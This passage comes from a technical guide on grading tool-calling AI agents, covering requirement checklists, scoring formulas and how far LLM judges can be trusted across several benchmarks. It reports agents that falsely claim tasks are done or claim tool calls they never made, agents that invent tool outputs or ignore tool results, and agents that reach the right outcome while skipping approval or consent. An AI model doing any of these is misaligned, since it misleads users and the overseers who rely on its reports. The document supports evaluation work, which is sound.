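The simplest checklist for finding omissions is the list of tools used in a reference solution. In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured what share of these expected tools agents called on ToolHop, a set of multi-step questions. Qwen2.5-7B without extra training called 66.4% of the expected tools and answered 16.7% of the questions correctly. After training with a method named ToolRL, the same model called slightly fewer, 63.2%, but answered 32.5% correctly. Calling the expected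 tools is therefore weak evidence that the agent did the task.

**Claims.** *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) grades agents against a list of facts, called claims, instead of a list of calls. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks on 36 real servers with 220 tools. Each task lists the claims that a correct answer must contain, 4.7 on average. An LLM judge checks the agent's final answer against one claim at a time and marks the claim as fulfilled (1), partially fulfilled (0.5) or not fulfilled (0). The run passes if the average score is at least 0.75. Experts also recorded a working sequence of calls for each task, but it doesn't affect whether a run passes, so an agent can use any calls that lead to the facts.

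The judge never sees the trace. That is reasonable when the user wants information, because an agent can rarely give the right facts without looking them up. It would not work for the refund, where the agent falsely says in its closing message that everything is done.

A claims list can also include facts the user didn't ask for. In one task, the user wants the abstract of a paper on ad controls, plus the date and locality of the company's campaign with the highest engagement rate. Two of the five claims are extras, namely the paper's title and the 15% rate that three campaigns share. An agent could lose marks for leaving these out, while an agent that left out only the abstract would still pass with a score of 0.8.

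*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) grades agents against written subgoals called "grading notes", such as "Agent should enable Wifi". The notes can cover tool calls, their order and what the agent tells the user. GPT-4.1 reads the trace and judges each note separately several times, and the majority verdict counts. Human graders mostly agreed with these verdicts, with Cohen's kappa between 0.60 and 0.94 in samples of 27 to 42 subgoals, but counting unclear cases as agreement raised those figures.

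The notes are only as good as their writer. For one set of tasks, GPT-4.1 drafted them from an existing benchmark and people revised them, but some problems remain:

- A currency task has a single note, which requires a call converting 2,048 US dollars into Chinese yuan. An agent that made the call and never told the user the result would get full marks.
- A task about yesterday's reminder has four notes, and at least two require a call to `get_current_timestamp`. An agent that already knew the date would lose those marks for skipping a pointless step.
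- A task about finding the user's city has one note for enabling Wi-Fi and another for enabling it after turning off low-battery mode. An agent that never enables Wi-Fi misses both, so one omission counts twice.

**Inferred requirements.** A new request has no prewritten list of requirements, so the judge has to derive one from the request, the agent's rules and the tool schemas. The schemas show which requirements the agent could meet. If the customer asks for a phone call and the agent has no tool for calling, the agent should say so, and the judge should look for that message instead of a call.

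Inferred lists tend to be too long. AgentPex's planner, for instance, included a second check of cancelled reservations that nobody had asked for. Fox and colleagues found that model-written fact lists were longer than human-written ones, so they added a step to separate core facts from background. For a tool-calling agent, requiring a quotation for each entry filters the list in a similar way. Writing the list before the judge sees the run keeps the point where the agent stopped from influencing what goes on it.

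### Matching requirements to the trace

With a list in hand, the judge can work through it as follows:

1. Split the request until each requirement concerns one action or one piece of information. "Refund the lamp and email me" becomes two entries, and a request about three orders becomes three.
2. Add what the agent's rules require, and note any conditions, such as "only if the policy allows a refund".
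3. For each entry, look for a call that would satisfy it and for the return that shows whether the call succeeded. Before deciding that there is none, check whether the agent met the requirement by another route.
4. Give the entry a status and cite the steps that support it.

The skeleton prompt had four statuses. Someone repairing an agent also needs to know why a requirement went unmet, and five statuses provide this:

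| Status | Evidence in the trace | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | a call and a successful return | `send_email` confirms that the message went out |
| Attempted but failed | a call without a successful return | `send_email` returns an error and the agent gives up |
| Blocked by an earlier failure | an unmet prerequisite that the agent couldn't fix | the payment system is down, so there is no refund to confirm |
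| Never attempted | no call, although the agent could have made one | the refund goes through, but the run ends without an email |
| Unnecessary | a return or message that removes the need | the policy check rules out a refund |

There is no status for "partly done", because splitting the request finely enough makes it redundant.

Only a requirement marked "never attempted" is always a coverage gap. A failed attempt may be the agent's fault, if it passed a bad address, or may result from a problem with the email server. A blocked requirement should be linked to the failure that blocked it, so that the evaluator doesn't count the same problem twice. If the agent can't go on, it still has to tell the customer, and the judge should check that it did.

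"Blocked" and "unnecessary" calls look alike in the trace because in both cases an expected call is missing after an earlier tool result. They differ in whether the customer is still owed something. For example, the shop still owes a refund if the payment system fails, but not if its policy rules the refund out.

The lampshade refund is awkward to judge because the call succeeded but the lamp's owner got no money for the lamp. The judge can mark the lamp's refund as attempted but failed and cite the wrong item number that stage A found, so that the final stage can merge the two findings.

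### The agent's word is not evidence

The agent in the refund run told the customer that everything was done. A judge that accepts this as proof will mark the email as sent. To guard against this error, Chong and colleagues instruct the judge in its prompt to mark a subgoal incomplete if the agent falsely implies that it used a tool, however good the answer sounds. If the agent only writes in its reasoning that it intends to call a tool, that doesn't count as a call either.

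In the tests for *ToolFailBench*, GLM-4-9B executed no valid call on any task that needed one, yet in several answers it named a tool as its source and gave plausible values. The judges' prompt therefore lists executed calls separately and rules out everything else as evidence, including text in the answer that looks like a call.

A successful return is better evidence, but it can also mislead. Chong and colleagues point out that a judge limited to the trace can't verify whether a database changed. If `send_email` reports success but the message never leaves the server, the requirement will look met. Where the result matters, code should check the system's state directly.

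### Covering only part of the request

Agents often do the first half of a request and stop. Gao and colleagues call this under-calling, which means failing to start the calls needed to answer the full question. In the three forms they describe, the agent answers without any tool, looks up only a film's director when the user also asked for an actor, or claims to use a tool without calling it. If a call returns an error or an empty result and the agent can't recover, they classify it as failed execution instead.

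The definition of under-calling is useful because it covers what the agent never started, but the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, applies it more crudely. It gives each failed run a single label and checks for under-calling first. If the search for the director fails and the agent gives up before looking for the actor, the run is labeled under-calling, even though the first problem was a failed call. Giving each requirement its own status would show that the agent tried and failed to find the director and never tried to find the actor.

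Bandi and colleagues give an idea of how common such gaps are. They used an LLM to assign a main cause to each of roughly 6,900 failed runs by 20 models. The most common cause, at 18.7%, was early termination, where the agent understood the task but stopped before finishing it. In another 10.5% of failed runs, the agent used no tools.

| Model | Stopped early | Used no tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.4% | 3.0% |
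| GPT-5.5 | 3.6% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.3% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.8% | 9.1% |

The newer model in each pair almost never stopped halfway, though a larger share of its failures involved no tool use. Both newer models also failed more often by combining correct tool outputs wrongly. This accounted for 19.8% of GPT-5.5's failures and 25.0% of Claude Opus 4.7's. For these models, a grader that checks only for missing calls will overlook many of the remaining errors. The judge that assigned these labels was given the experts' own sequence of calls, so the labels may partly reflect that sequence.

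### Skipped tools and ignored results

An agent can make a required call and then ignore the result. The call appears in the trace, so a check for omissions passes, but the user is no better off than if the agent had skipped the call. *ToolFailBench* distinguishes this fault from a skipped call.

The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the agent needs a tool, and the simulated tool returns a value that differs from what a model would probably remember, so the answer shows which value the agent used. For example, the tool might return a stock price of $247.83 when the model would expect about $180 based on its training data. The agent should answer the other 250 questions directly.

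Four labels describe the failures:

- **Skipped tool:** the agent executed no valid call.
- **Ignored result:** it called the tool, but its answer doesn't reflect the returned data.
- **Fabricated output:** it called the tool and added invented data to the answer.
- **Unnecessary call:** it used a tool for a question that needed none.

A program with fixed rules and two LLM judges, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, each label every run. The majority label is final, and if all three differ, the program's label is used. The table shows percentages for five of the 19 models. The last column covers the 250 direct questions, and the others cover the 750 tasks that need a tool.

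| Model | Correct tool use | Skipped | Ignored | Fabricated | Unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

On the tool tasks, 18 of the 19 models failed most often by skipping the tool, while Llama-3.1-8B failed more often by ignoring the tool's result. The two Llama models also called tools on most of the direct questions, but no other model did so on more than 1.6% of them. A grader that rewards only coverage would not detect these calls.

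The judges were most useful for ignored results, because the program looks for the returned value in the answer and can miss a faithful paraphrase. Together, the two judges overruled the program in 8.4% of cases, and the average rate of correct tool use rose from 71.1% under the program's rules to 75.0%.

A judge adds little to the detection of skipped tools, since the trace lists the executed calls. But the raters' raw agreement on this label was only 89%. Some of the disagreement may come from differing definitions, because the program looks for any executed call, while one judge's prompt requires a call to the expected tool. Code should check whether a call took place, leaving the judge to decide whether the answer used the result.

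Each task in *ToolFailBench* has a single user message and needs at most one tool, so the results don't show how often agents drop the later parts of a longer request.

### Grouping omissions across runs

A developer with hundreds of graded runs needs to know which gaps recur. Chong and colleagues use GPT-4.1 to group them in two steps. For every subgoal that at least one judge run marked incomplete, the model first condenses the judge's explanation into a short error label. It then merges labels with similar meanings but keeps errors that involve different tools separate. People who labelled the same runs independently disagreed with 6% to 23% of the errors identified.

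The method groups errors by meaning and doesn't link causes to effects. In one airline task, GPT-4o-mini invented a price of $2,613, higher than the real cost, and so never made the booking. That error led to three more, and the method listed all four separately. A status of "blocked" with a pointer to the invented price would have shown the developer where to start.

### Outcomes instead of named tools

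One objection to any list of required steps is that it penalizes agents for completing the task another way, such as by skipping `get_order` when the customer has already given the item number.

The usual reply is to state requirements as outcomes. The list would then require that the lamp's owner has a refund and a confirmation, however the agent got them. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) uses this approach. Its 47 simulated cases are based on real ones in which an advocate helped a patient get care, for example by finding out which insurance plan pays for a new walker. Each required outcome can have several acceptable end states, and the agent needs to reach only one.

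This works for `get_order`, but it fails for the policy check. Suppose the agent refunds the right lamp and sends the email without checking the policy, and the shop's rules happen to allow the refund. The customer's account and inbox look the same as if the agent had checked. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success", meaning that the agent reached the correct end state while violating a mandatory constraint.

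Vasudevan and colleagues could measure how often this happens because their software also checks every action for permission and evidence when the agent takes it. Across 14 models, agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs. In 254 of those 921 (28%), they broke at least one procedural rule, and in 164 they lacked a necessary permission. Most permission failures in the study concerned the patient's consent.

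Checking the procedure also changes how the models compare. Claude Opus 5 reached all the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%. When runs also had to follow the procedural rules, both models had a pass rate of 52.5%.

The case summary that agents received didn't include the permission rules, so the agents had to infer some of them. Expecting an agent to get consent before sharing medical records seems fair. For less obvious rules, a grader that has to quote the violated instruction might not find one.

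So a list of outcomes also needs a list of conditions on how the agent reaches them. These conditions don't have to name tools. For example, either a manager's written permission or a call to `check_refund_policy` would meet the condition "A valid approval existed before the refund", if the shop's rules treat the two as equal. Because the refund depends on this approval, the dependency stage can report if it is missing.

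Other required steps produce nothing that later calls need. Sharma and colleagues studied an airline agent that had to use a `calculate` tool for arithmetic. In 11 instances it did the sum in its message instead, such as adding $248 and $259 to get $507. That sum is right and the final state is the same, so the agent passes an outcome check. It also passes the dependency stage, because no later call needed the calculator's output. The judge can find this omission only if the list includes the rule, and the entry must name the tool because the rule requires using it.

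## Turning findings into scores

The stages produce a list of findings, which contains two correctness errors and one coverage gap for the refund run. This list is enough to repair a single run, but comparing two versions of an agent over hundreds of runs requires scores. The same findings can give very different scores, depending on what the evaluator counts and what it divides by.

### Four formulas

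Verma and colleagues use ordinary code to compare an agent's calls with the expected ones. Their formulas need a few symbols:

- `G` is the list of the agent's calls in order, and `E` is the list of expected calls in order.
- `N(G)` and `N(E)` are the sets of tool names in those lists, with each name included once.
- `|X|` is the number of items in X, `X \ Y` means the items in X that are not in Y, and `X ∩ Y` means the items in both.
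- `s(g)` is the mark for one call's argument names. It is 1 if they match those of the expected call to the same tool, 0.5 if they include all of those and some extras, and 0 if one is missing or the reference doesn't use the tool.

```text
tool selection      = max(0, 1 − (|N(G) \ N(E)| + |N(E) \ N(G)|) / |N(E)|)
parameter structure = sum of s(g) over the agent's calls / |G|
sequence            = number of positions where G and E have the same tool / |E|
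coverage            = |N(G) ∩ N(E)| / |N(E)|
```

The refund task needed four calls, and the agent made two, `get_order` and `issue_refund`. It called no unexpected tools and missed two expected ones, so tool selection is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Both calls had the right argument names, so parameter structure is 1.0. The agent's second call was the refund instead of the policy check, so only the first position matches and sequence is 1/4 = 0.25. Coverage is 2/4 = 0.5. The unweighted mean of the four scores is 0.5625.

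The agent refunded a lampshade instead of a lamp, but its parameter structure score is still perfect because the formula checks only that the call has an `order_id` and an `item_id`. If the agent had also passed the optional `method` parameter with its default value, and the reference had left it out, the score would drop to 0.75, even though the extra argument is harmless.

Ignoring values makes more sense in the benchmark these formulas come from, where agents often have only placeholders to pass. The LLM judges are also instructed not to assess values. An evaluator who uses the formulas for an agent that receives real tool outputs needs a separate check on values.

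Scoring some other possible runs shows what the formulas reward.

| Run | Tool selection | Parameters | Sequence | Coverage | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original run | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Everything right, but no email | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| All four calls, but for the lampshade | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Everything right, then a second refund for the lamp | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
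| No calls | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

An agent that pays twice loses no marks because two of the formulas count each tool name once and the sequence formula stops at the end of the expected list. An agent that makes no tool calls gets a quarter of the marks because it has made no call with bad arguments. Verma and colleagues exclude runs without calls, so these unearned marks don't affect their results, but they would affect the results of anyone who reused the formulas without that filter.

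Verma and colleagues weight the four scores equally because they consider them orthogonal and see no principled reason to prefer one. But a missing call lowers three of the scores, so equal weighting counts it three times, and a wrong value lowers none of them. Tool selection and coverage are also always the same number when the agent calls no unexpected tools.

The formulas also rank GPT-5.4 surprisingly low. On the easiest version of the queries, it averaged 82.0%, behind Llama-3.3-70B with 96.1% and even Llama-3.1-8B with 89.3%. GPT-5.4 may have planned worse, but the formulas also deduct marks for sensible extra calls and for equivalent tools with different names, as Verma and colleagues acknowledge. They needed a fixed standard for judges, and the formulas are less convincing as a way to rank agents.

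A few scores are worth working out by hand before trusting such code. In one published case, about a power grid, the agent called both expected tools and one extra. The reported coverage is 0.67 "(extra call penalised)", but the coverage formula ignores extra calls and gives 1.0.

### Counting only correct calls

A stricter evaluator would credit only fully correct calls. In the refund run, only `get_order` would earn credit, because the refund had the wrong item number and no approval.

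The score for one correct call depends on how accuracy is defined. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines tool call accuracy as the number of correct calls divided by the number of calls in the reference, which gives 1 in 4 here. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines tool-use accuracy as the number of correct calls divided by the number the agent made, which gives 1 in 2. Despite their similar names, the first is a form of recall and the second a form of precision. An agent that stopped after `get_order` would score 25% by the first and 100% by the second.

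Reporting both numbers avoids the confusion. *ARCHER* (2026), a study of reasoning in small language models, reports both and counts a call as a match only if its quantities, operation type and position all fit the reference. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating agents, pairs each of the agent's calls with at most one expected call. Under that rule, the run with the second refund would have four matches among five calls, so its precision would fall to 0.8.

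### When one mistake lowers two scores

The wrong refund and the skipped policy check can each count against correctness, coverage or both, and the choice changes the coverage score a lot:

| Rule for coverage | Refund run |
|---|---|
| Count each expected tool that the agent called | 2/4 |
| Count each requirement that the agent met correctly | 1/4 |
| Count each fault once, under correctness where possible | 3/4 |

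The last rule leaves the email as the only gap. It suits a developer who wants to know how many separate things to fix, but it would mislead a shop manager, who might take 3/4 to mean the customer got most of what they asked for. The second rule is better for the manager, even though it counts some faults under both headings.

*When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (2026), a study of how speech-recognition errors affect voice agents, handles the overlap in two ways. When a transcript error turns a correct result into a wrong one, the study assigns the failure only to the first category that fits, in a fixed order from malformed output to wrong argument value. It also splits accuracy into two factors that measure different weaknesses, so nothing counts twice. The first is the share of cases with the right tool, and the second is the share of those cases that also have the right arguments. Their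 product is the share of fully correct calls. In the refund run, the agent called 2 of 4 expected tools and got the arguments right in 1 of those 2 calls, which gives 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/4. The calculation is this simple only because the agent made no extra calls.

### Steps after an earlier failure

Suppose the agent misreads the order number as 5521. It looks up that order, checks the policy for an item in it, refunds the item and confirms the refund by email. Compared with the reference, all four calls are wrong. After the first mistake, the agent can't make the other three match because it never receives the lamp's item number.

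*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) shows how this can spoil a measurement. The study aimed to estimate how badly early mistakes damage later calls and how often agents recover. Exact matching against a fixed reference determined the answer in advance, yet the statistical fit still produced seemingly precise estimates and passed its diagnostic tests. The proposed remedy is to credit a call if it continues correctly from the value the agent actually has. The agent with the misread order number would then get three of four calls right.

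Neither score is enough alone. A score of three out of four fairly measures how well the agent follows a procedure, but it doesn't show that the money went to the wrong place.

When a tool fails, an agent's score depends on whether steps it couldn't take are counted. If the payment system is down, a careful agent can still look up the order, get approval, try the refund and tell the customer about the problem. It has then met two of four requirements, which reflects the service the customer got. Leaving out the failed refund and the email that depended on it gives a score of two of two, which better describes the agent's own performance.

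A related problem arises when a score has nothing to measure. *Agent Seer* leaves the ordering score out of its average if the agent called only one tool, and *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* reports a ratio as unavailable if its denominator is zero. Both approaches are safer than that of the parameter formula, which gives full marks to a run without calls.

### Errors that should decide the result

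Averaging scores lets an agent make up for a serious error by doing easy things well, and a cap prevents this. *ParaAgent*, which trains agents with scores from a judge, uses three yes-or-no verdicts to set the reward for an answer. An answer that passes all three earns 1.5, and one that fails any of them earns at most 0.5. If the answer contains claims that the tool results don't support, it earns at most 0, however good it is otherwise.

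The shop could similarly fail any run that refunds the wrong item or refunds without approval. Taking the lowest score instead of the mean is a cruder way to get a similar effect. Under the four formulas, it would give the original run 0.25 but still give full marks to the run that made all four calls for the lampshade. A cap can lower a run's score only if some stage has found the error.

Under a cap, a judge's false finding fails a good run, whereas in an average it would only lower the score by a few points. The list of errors that trigger a cap should therefore be short and fixed in advance, and code or a person should confirm each such finding where possible.

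### Equal averages, opposite failures

Suppose two agents attempt the lamp refund. The first looks up the order, gets approval and stops. The second completes the task correctly, then refunds four other items nobody asked about.

| | Stops early | Refunds too much |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calls | 2 of 2 | 4 of 8 |
| Requirements met | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The F1 score doesn't separate the two runs either. Both get 0.67, although the first customer only has to ask again and the second agent has given away four refunds. The four formulas even give the second run a higher score, a perfect 1.0 against 0.625, because its extra calls repeat an expected tool after the expected sequence has ended.

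Separate scores for correctness and coverage would show the difference here, but they can hide the timing of calls, such as when an agent issues a refund in the same message as its policy check. *AuditKIT* gives an example of three runs that have identical F1 scores and differ only in how they group calls into turns. It adds one score that falls when an agent makes independent calls one after another, and another that falls when the agent groups calls that the reference keeps apart, as with the premature refund.

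### Microsoft's evaluators

Microsoft's tool call accuracy evaluator gives a single score from 1 to 5. According to Microsoft's *Agent evaluators (preview) (classic)*, an LLM judge bases the score on how relevant and helpful the tools were, whether the parameters were correct, and how many calls were missing or excessive. By default, a score of 3 or more passes. Runs with a wrong item number, a missing email or a pointless extra lookup could therefore all score 3 and pass.

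The details beneath the score are more useful than the score or the pass alone. The sample output lists missing and excess calls separately and gives the percentage of correct calls for each tool. A pass can also mean the evaluator graded nothing, because in this version a run with an unsupported tool passes automatically, with a note explaining why.

According to Microsoft's documentation, the newer version of the platform keeps the combined score and adds evaluators for some of the score's parts. The table shows what each evaluator should report for the original refund run.

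| Evaluator | What it checks | Refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | the necessary tools and no others | fail |
| Tool input accuracy | every argument, on six criteria | fail, because of the item number |
| Tool call success | technical errors | pass |
| Task navigation efficiency | the calls against an expected list | fail, with precision 1.0 and recall 0.5 |

The last row assumes that the expected list contains only tool names. This evaluator needs no judge model and can require an exact match, require the same order but allow extra calls, or accept any order. The list can also include arguments, but the documented format keys them by tool name, so it seems unable to represent two refunds with different item numbers.

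None of these evaluators specifically checks whether one call had the permission it needed from another. Task adherence comes closest because it compares the agent's actions with its rules, but an agent can fail it by breaking any rule.

Scores with the same name aren't always comparable, even when they come from the same company. A 2025 copy of Microsoft's documentation shows a tool call accuracy of 1.0 against a threshold of 0.8, with a true-or-false verdict for each call. The evaluator in *ToolCallAccuracyEvaluator.cs*, part of Microsoft's .NET software, returns only true or false. A report should therefore give the evaluator's version and threshold along with the score.

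### Percentages in MCP-Bench

*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 104 tasks with 250 tools. Code calculates the share of calls with a valid tool name, with arguments that fit the schema, and without a runtime error. A judge, o4-mini by default, then scores six criteria out of 10 each, including parameter accuracy and dependency handling.

The judge's prompt asks for a percentage first. For each mark, the judge divides the number of defects by the number of opportunities for one, then converts the result:

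| Defects | Mark |
|---|---|
| 0–10% | 9–10 |
| 10–30% | 7–9 |
| 30–50% | 5–7 |
| 50–70% | 3–5 |
| 70–100% | 0–3 |

Percentages make short and long runs comparable and force the judge to count before it gives a mark. But the prompt isn't consistent about what to count. The rubric for parameter accuracy counts calls with perfect parameters, while the worked examples count individual parameters. In the refund run, one of two calls has a wrong parameter, so the defect rate is 50% and the mark is 5. If the judge counts individual parameters instead, one of three is wrong, and the mark can be anything from 5 to 7. The prompt's examples also give a defect rate of 20% a 7 in one place and an 8 in another.

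The prompt is also strict about what counts as perfect. One redundant call reduces the affected portion of the task to 0%, even if the agent completed it correctly. Wordiness can also keep work from counting as perfect, so the same flaw may lower several marks. The judge must start from a default of 4 to 5 and is told that most runs should score between 4 and 6. A score of 5 may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the run. To reduce the effect of the prompt's layout, Wang and colleagues shuffle the order of the criteria, run the judge five times and average the results.

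Proportional scoring can also hide harm. An agent that makes ten errors in 100 calls gets the same score as one that makes one error in ten calls, which is fair to the agent with the longer task. But if the errors are wrong refunds of similar size, the first agent loses the shop about ten times as much money.

The overall scores that Wang and colleagues publish match a plain average of four group scores. One group combines the three rates computed by code, and the other three are pairs of judge marks for task completion, tool use and planning. All 20 models score above 0.91 on the code group, so it adds almost the same amount to every overall score. GPT-5's overall score of 0.749 is about 1.75 times Llama-3.1-8B's 0.428, but on the judge's marks alone, GPT-5's average of 0.67 is about two and a half times Llama-3.1-8B's 0.26.

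## How far the grades can be trusted

The scores in the last section depend on the judge's findings being right. Researchers measure how often a judge is right by comparing its findings with those of a scorer they trust, usually people or code. AgentJudgeBench, the source of the four formulas above, does this for tool calls.

### AgentJudgeBench's experiment

Verma and colleagues generated 3,808 synthetic tasks from 15 business areas, such as contract management and energy grids. Each task offers the agent 8 to 19 tools and requires two to five calls, which follow one of six dependency patterns. Each request comes in an easy, a medium and a hard version. The harder versions are vaguer about which tools and values the user needs, but the expected calls stay the same.

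Five agent models wrote calls for these requests: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B, SmolLM3-3B and GPT-5.4. They planned all the calls at once and never ran a tool. Six judges then graded the calls: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. Every judge graded each set of calls twice, once with the expected calls in its prompt and once without, which made 321,648 pairs of gradings. The study dates from August 2026, and all six judges are weaker than the best models at the end of that year.

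The judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for tool selection, parameter structure, sequence and coverage. Code scores the same four things with the formulas. Alignment measures how close the two are:

`alignment = 100 × average of (1 − |judge's mark − code's score|)`

For the original refund run, code gives 0.5, 1.0, 0.25 and 0.5. A judge that gives 0.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 is off by 0.25 on one of the four scores, so its alignment is about 94%.

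Judges did worse on harder requests. Averaged over all judges and agent models, alignment fell from 90.5% on easy requests to 78.6% on hard ones when judges had to work out the right calls themselves, and from 88.9% to 80.9% when they were given the expected calls. The first drop is about one and a half times as large as the second. Across task shapes, judges given the expected calls did best where one call feeds several independent ones (about 93%) and worst where several branches meet in one call (about 83%).

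The rewriting may have caused some of the fall. Three language models checked a sample of 198 tasks, and for 46 of them, at least one model flagged that the hard request might no longer require the expected calls. If those flags are correct, the code's grade may sometimes be wrong when the judge disagrees with it.

### A judge that always awards full marks

An alignment of 79% has to be compared with a baseline. If a judge ignored the calls and gave 1 for everything, its distance from the code's score would be exactly what the agent lost. Its alignment would therefore equal the agent's average score, which is 56% for the refund run. Verma and colleagues don't report this baseline, but readers can calculate it from the published agent scores.

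The real judges' alignment falls as requests get harder, but the full-marks judge's calculated alignment falls further, from 88.9% on easy requests to 75.5% on hard ones. Agents make more mistakes on hard requests, so any judge that overlooks many mistakes will lose alignment there.

The next table gives the results for hard requests, with the full-marks figures calculated from the agents' scores.

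| Agent model | Full marks for everything | Six judges, without expected calls | Best judge, with expected calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.5 | 83.3 to 84.6 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0 | 81.1 to 81.7 | 84.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 | 75.9 to 79.0 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | 78.4 to 81.2 | 81.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5 | 69.0 to 73.3 | 77.8 |

Without the expected calls, the best judges grading Llama-3.3-70B reached 84.6%, compared with 84.5% for a baseline that gives everything full marks. On that agent's easy and medium requests, none of the six judges beat the baseline. The published averages may weight the dependency shapes differently, which can shift a figure by up to 1.5 points, so the small differences for the first two agents mean little. For GPT-5.4 and SmolLM3-3B, the best judges were about eight points above the baseline and clearly found real faults.

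Verma and colleagues summarize the judges' alignment in the hard results as 77% to 82% and call this a structural ceiling, meaning that a more capable judge wouldn't exceed it. The full range is wider, from 69.0% to 84.6%, and depends mostly on which agent was being graded. For any one agent, the six judges were within 0.6 to 4.3 points of each other. A simpler explanation is that the judges gave full marks most of the time, which kept their alignment close to the agent's own score.

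The prompt encouraged this leniency by requiring scores to default to 1.0 unless there was a clear violation. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to 0.5, average alignment on hard requests rose by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B and 4.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, but by at most one point for the three other agents. So the default explains part of the leniency towards weak agents, but with strong agents the judges seem to have had trouble finding the errors.

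A judge can match the baseline by giving everything full marks, or by finding some real errors and reporting enough false ones to cancel the gain. Alignment is the same in both cases, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

### Anchoring on the expected calls

QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B judged better when given the right answer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 unexpectedly did worse, losing an average of 3.9 and 1.5 points respectively. Most of the loss was in the sequence score, where Gemini's alignment fell from 80.4% to 64.2%.

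Verma and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the judges' habit of following a reference. The same habit appeared in the tests of single arguments. They give two opposing accounts of its effect. In the first, judges see the expected order and mark down other orders that would work just as well. In the second, the reference makes judges too generous, and they overlook a missing step. The first account can't explain the loss unless the judges were even stricter than the code, because the code also marks down any departure from the expected order.

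Of the three published cases meant to illustrate the second, only one does. In that case, a user had left cheese at 20°C for six and a half hours and wanted the growth rate of the bacteria, a safe storage temperature and the shelf life at that temperature. The agent made the first two calls and left out the third, so the code's sequence score was 2/3. When the prompt included the expected calls, Gemini gave full marks because the agent's two calls were in a logical order. When the prompt didn't include the expected calls, Gemini gave 0.5, which is closer to the code's score, but its reason was a supposedly redundant call. It missed the omitted third call both times.

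The code's scores in the two other cases don't fit the formulas. In the cloud-bill case, the sequence score is 0.33, although a task with two expected calls can only score 0, 0.5 or 1. In the power-grid case from the last section, coverage should be 1.0 instead of 0.67. Gemini's full marks for coverage were therefore correct and the 0.5 it gave without the reference was wrong, which is the reverse of what the case is meant to show. All three cases come from a set that Verma and colleagues selected because the reference had made the judge more generous, so they can't show how often that happens.

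In a control experiment, Verma and colleagues replaced the expected calls with those of another task of the same shape and had two judges grade Llama-3.3-70B again using these wrong references.

| Judge and requests | Right reference | Wrong reference | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, easy | 90.7 | 92.5 | 95.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard | 78.9 | 78.9 | 84.6 |
| QwQ-32B, easy | 96.6 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
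| QwQ-32B, hard | 84.6 | 84.6 | 84.4 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that QwQ-32B ignores a reference that makes no sense, which is plausible. They also conclude that Gemini anchors to any reference, whatever it contains. This is odd, because the wrong references listed calls for unrelated tasks. A judge that followed them would have rejected nearly every call, and its alignment would have collapsed. Gemini's fell by less than six points, so it probably wasn't following the content. Having a reference in the prompt seems to have changed how strictly it marked.

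The experiment shows that a reference can make a judge perform worse, but the cause is unclear, and the wording of the prompts may be part of it. Verma and colleagues describe the two versions as identical apart from the expected calls, but the printed texts differ in other ways. Only the version with the reference has the judge treat the code's score as the truth, and only the version without it has the judge accept any tool that plausibly helps. On hard requests, the scores with the right reference are also lower than in the main results, where Gemini scored 82.2% and QwQ-32B 87.5% on the same agent.

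Whether a reference answer helps a judge may depend on how many right answers the task has. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) varied what judges were shown on seven benchmarks. A reference answer helped on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary cancelled most of the benefit of showing the judge the source article. A news story can be summarized well in many ways, and many tool-calling tasks can also be completed well in several ways. What the judge was shown mattered more than which of three judges was used, even though their prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17.

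When the expected calls exist, code can calculate these four scores exactly, using almost no compute. A judge that is given those calls mostly duplicates the work of a short program. It adds something only where the program is too rigid, such as when two independent calls appear in a different order from the reference.

### Rubrics, reasoning and juries

Verma and colleagues also tried several common ways to improve a judge:

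| Change | Effect on alignment |
|---|---|
| A detailed rubric for each score instead of a free-form prompt | +4.8 to +6.5 points for one judge, −0.8 to +3.9 for another |
| Reasoning before the verdict (QwQ-32B) | at most 0.3 points |
| A different temperature, the setting for randomness in a model's output | at most 0.6 points |
| A jury of all six judges | no better than the best single judge |

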